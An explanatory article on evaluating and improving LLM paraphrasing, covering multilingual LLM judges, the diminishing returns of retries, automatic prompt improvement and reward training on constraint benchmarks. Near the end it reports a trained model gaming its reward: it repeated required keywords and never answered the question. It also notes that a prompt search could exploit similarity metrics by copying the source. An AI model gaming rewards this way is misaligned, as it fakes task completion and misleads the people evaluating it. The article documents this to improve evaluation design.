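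| Language | Correlation with human grades | Drop after adding or removing a negation in a title | Drop after deleting a sentence from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.77 | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| German | 0.76 | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.76 | 2.41 | 0.17 |
| Hindi | 0.75 | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Urdu | 0.75 | 2.76 | 0.11 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 2.53 | 0.07 |
| Telugu | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.07 |

The judge clearly detected negation in every language, which similarity scores often fail to do. A missing sentence hardly changed its grades, and replacing specific words in a summary with more general ones lowered them by 0.03 points at most. A paraphrase that leaves something out may therefore get a good grade, so a judge's prompt should explicitly include a check for missing content.

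Weaker judges had larger gaps between languages. Llama 3.1 8B's grades had a correlation with human grades of 0.50 in English and 0.32 in Telugu. Adding a reference answer to the prompt made most models' grades less like the human ones. A judge of paraphrases needs the source text, but it may do better without a reference paraphrase.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) asked five models to judge parallel versions of correct answers, covering 25 languages in all. The average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only about 0.3. As in the study of scientific claims by Wu, Ho and colleagues, lopsided verdicts can make kappa misleadingly low. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 97.7 percent of the answers but had a kappa of 0.14. Even so, some judges made many errors, and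 GPT-4o rejected about a third of the reference summaries. Yes-or-no verdicts were generally more consistent than grades from 1 to 5, which is a reason to ask a judge several narrow yes-or-no questions.

### Three related languages

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, looked for the kinds of judgement that transfer between languages. Six models wrote customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5-mini graded 100 conversations per model and language. The researchers then ranked the six models in each language and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

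τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

This simple version ignores ties. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable, with values of roughly 0.6 or more. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report values near zero, such as −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian. To measure how well the writer had followed its instructions, they also had the judge infer the original settings from each conversation, and those rankings changed considerably too.

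The result for coherence is doubtful, however, because the paper's average grades rank the six models in almost the same order in all three languages, and only models with similar grades change places. The result for following instructions is better supported. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.36 in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian. Even this difference may not be due to an error by the judge, because the model could have written better conversations in Hungarian.

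Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian made almost no difference, and six different judges gave nearly the same results in Finnish, so the prompt language and the judge can't explain the changes. Chung and Freienthal recommend collecting about 100 human ratings in each language and checking the judge against them. At the rates Karne paid, that would cost $63 to $100 per reader.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that many rely on a single LLM judge without adequate human checks. Adding votes may not help. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting across languages raised accuracy by about one point on four sets of questions but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two.

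Checking a sample by hand also has limits. If a reader finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen paraphrases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no errors. Each language should also have its own sample, because good results in English would otherwise hide bad ones in Serbian.

### How much do retries help?

When a check rejects a paraphrase, the simplest repair is to run the same prompt again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the share of texts that pass within k tries is

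1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.745, the average joint success in MTM-Bench, three tries give 1 − 0.255³, or 98 percent. This assumes that every text is equally difficult. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the texts succeed with a probability of 0.9 and the other 20 percent with a probability of 0.125. The average is still 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.745, but three tries now give only 87 percent:

| Try | Total passed, equal texts | Total passed, mixed texts | Success rate of this try, mixed texts |
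|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 83.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 86.5% | 16.3% |

Easy texts pass early, so later tries go mostly to difficult ones. By the third try, 95 percent of the remaining texts are difficult. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proved that this always happens when tasks differ in difficulty and each try is independent. He also calculated the effect from recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 programming tasks. One try solved 59.7 percent of them, and up to four tries solved 70.0 percent. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, four tries would have solved 97 percent. Each additional solution cost about 3 dollars on the second try and 10 dollars on the fourth.

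Tests of banking agents show the same split. In *Bank-World* (2026), the model listed as Opus passed 6 of 25 tasks in all eight attempts and never passed 8 others. Switching models may not help with the hard cases either. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues found that five open models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones.

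The usefulness of retries also depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose a judge approves every good paraphrase but also 20 percent of the bad ones (an invented figure). About 2 percent of the approved paraphrases would be bad for the easy texts above, and 58 percent for the difficult ones, because the model produces many more bad candidates for those. More tries would increase the number of approved paraphrases without lowering the share that are bad.

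A developer can estimate how many texts fail occasionally and how many fail nearly every time by running 50 texts ten times each and looking at the pass rate for each text. If some texts nearly always fail, it is better to stop after two tries and change the prompt or send the failing text to a person.

### Repairs that change the prompt or the model

Four general repairs do more than a retry. In the table, the costs of automatic prompt improvement come from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), and the costs of training come from Pyatkin and colleagues.

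| Repair | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A longer input for every text | Helped with small edits, but not consistently with difficult paraphrase types |
| Separate passes | At least one extra model call per text | Large gain for one model, losses for another |
| Automatic prompt improvement | 1,000 to 2,000 model calls per search, paid once | Large gains in following a template, on mathematics only |
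| Training with checked rewards | About a day on eight processors and 60,000 to 100,000 prompts | Large gains on checkable rules, with some loss of quality |

Examples are the easiest repair to try, and they helped with Wikipedia edits in the experiment by Quaremba and colleagues. A developer can use paraphrases that people have corrected, choosing those that resemble the most common failures.

The rules can be divided between several calls, for example by having the first paraphrase the text and the second remove banned phrases. Pyatkin and colleagues tested something similar with two versions of Qwen2.5 7B that they had trained to follow constraints. The models either received a constraint together with the task or rewrote a finished answer to satisfy it. The version that already had chat training satisfied unfamiliar constraints 45.9 percent of the time when it received them with the task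 and 71.7 percent when it rewrote an answer. The version without chat training did worse when rewriting, at 50.0 percent compared with 55.8 percent. A program checked only whether the constraint was satisfied, so the rewriting may have damaged the content.

Each additional rewrite can change the meaning, so the final checks should compare the last version with the source text. They should also cover all the rules again, because removing a banned phrase can break another rule.

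### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

AloLab, developed by Galeone and colleagues, improves a system prompt automatically. It runs the prompt on a set of tasks, and a program checks which answers are correct and in valid JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the successes and failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, the system keeps the version that did best on a separate set of tasks. For school mathematics problems, the table gives the percentage of answers that were both correct and in valid JSON.

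| Model | Short hand-written prompt | After AloLab |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 95.2 |

The two zeros occurred because Gemma and GPT-4o put every JSON object in a code fence, which the parser rejected. AloLab added an instruction not to use code fences, but a developer could have achieved the same result by removing them with software. With the hand-written prompt, 88.4 percent of Gemma's answers and 95.7 percent of GPT-4o's were correct once a program had extracted them.

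In a second case, Llama wrote formulas for harder mathematics problems in LaTeX, whose backslashes broke the JSON. AloLab changed the notation so that fractions were written like "3/4", and the share of usable answers rose from 8.5 to 39.0 percent. For paraphrasing too, removing the cause of an error can work better than telling the model to avoid it.

The results depend on the model that rewrites the prompt. With Claude 3 Haiku as the rewriter, Llama's average fell to 61.0 percent, and three of five searches ended below 50 percent. Even with Sonnet, one of the five searches for Qwen did not improve the results. A developer should therefore run several searches and test the best prompt on new texts.

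Mathematics also has answers that a program can check, whereas a paraphrasing service would have to use a similarity score or an LLM judge. An automatic prompt search would exploit the weaknesses of either. If it maximises similarity, for example, the highest-scoring prompt may be one that makes the model copy the source text.

### Training with automatically checked rewards

Developers who can train an open model can reward it for outputs that pass a program's checks. Pyatkin and colleagues first tested whether good scores on IFEval, the English test of checkable constraints, carry over to new rules. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent on IFBench, although even some small models exceeded 80 percent on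 IFEval. They conclude that most models have overfitted to the familiar constraints, learning those rules better than the general skill of following constraints. The new rules may also be harder, which would explain part of the gap.

In training, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program rewarded each answer for the constraints it satisfied. The best results came from prompts that combined several constraints. The method improved an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 on both tests, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality:

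| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

A model can earn the reward without doing the task. One prompt contained a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never answered the question.

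To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores general quality. If V is the reward for the constraints and S the quality score, an answer with V above zero receives

V + 1 if S > 7, or V − 0.5 if S ≤ 7

This restored most of the lost quality but removed much of the gain on unfamiliar constraints, as the last row of the table shows. For paraphrasing, the quality score would have to measure faithfulness to the source text. If the reward checked only for valid JSON and the absence of banned phrases, "The mayor spoke" would get full marks even though it leaves out the failed reform.
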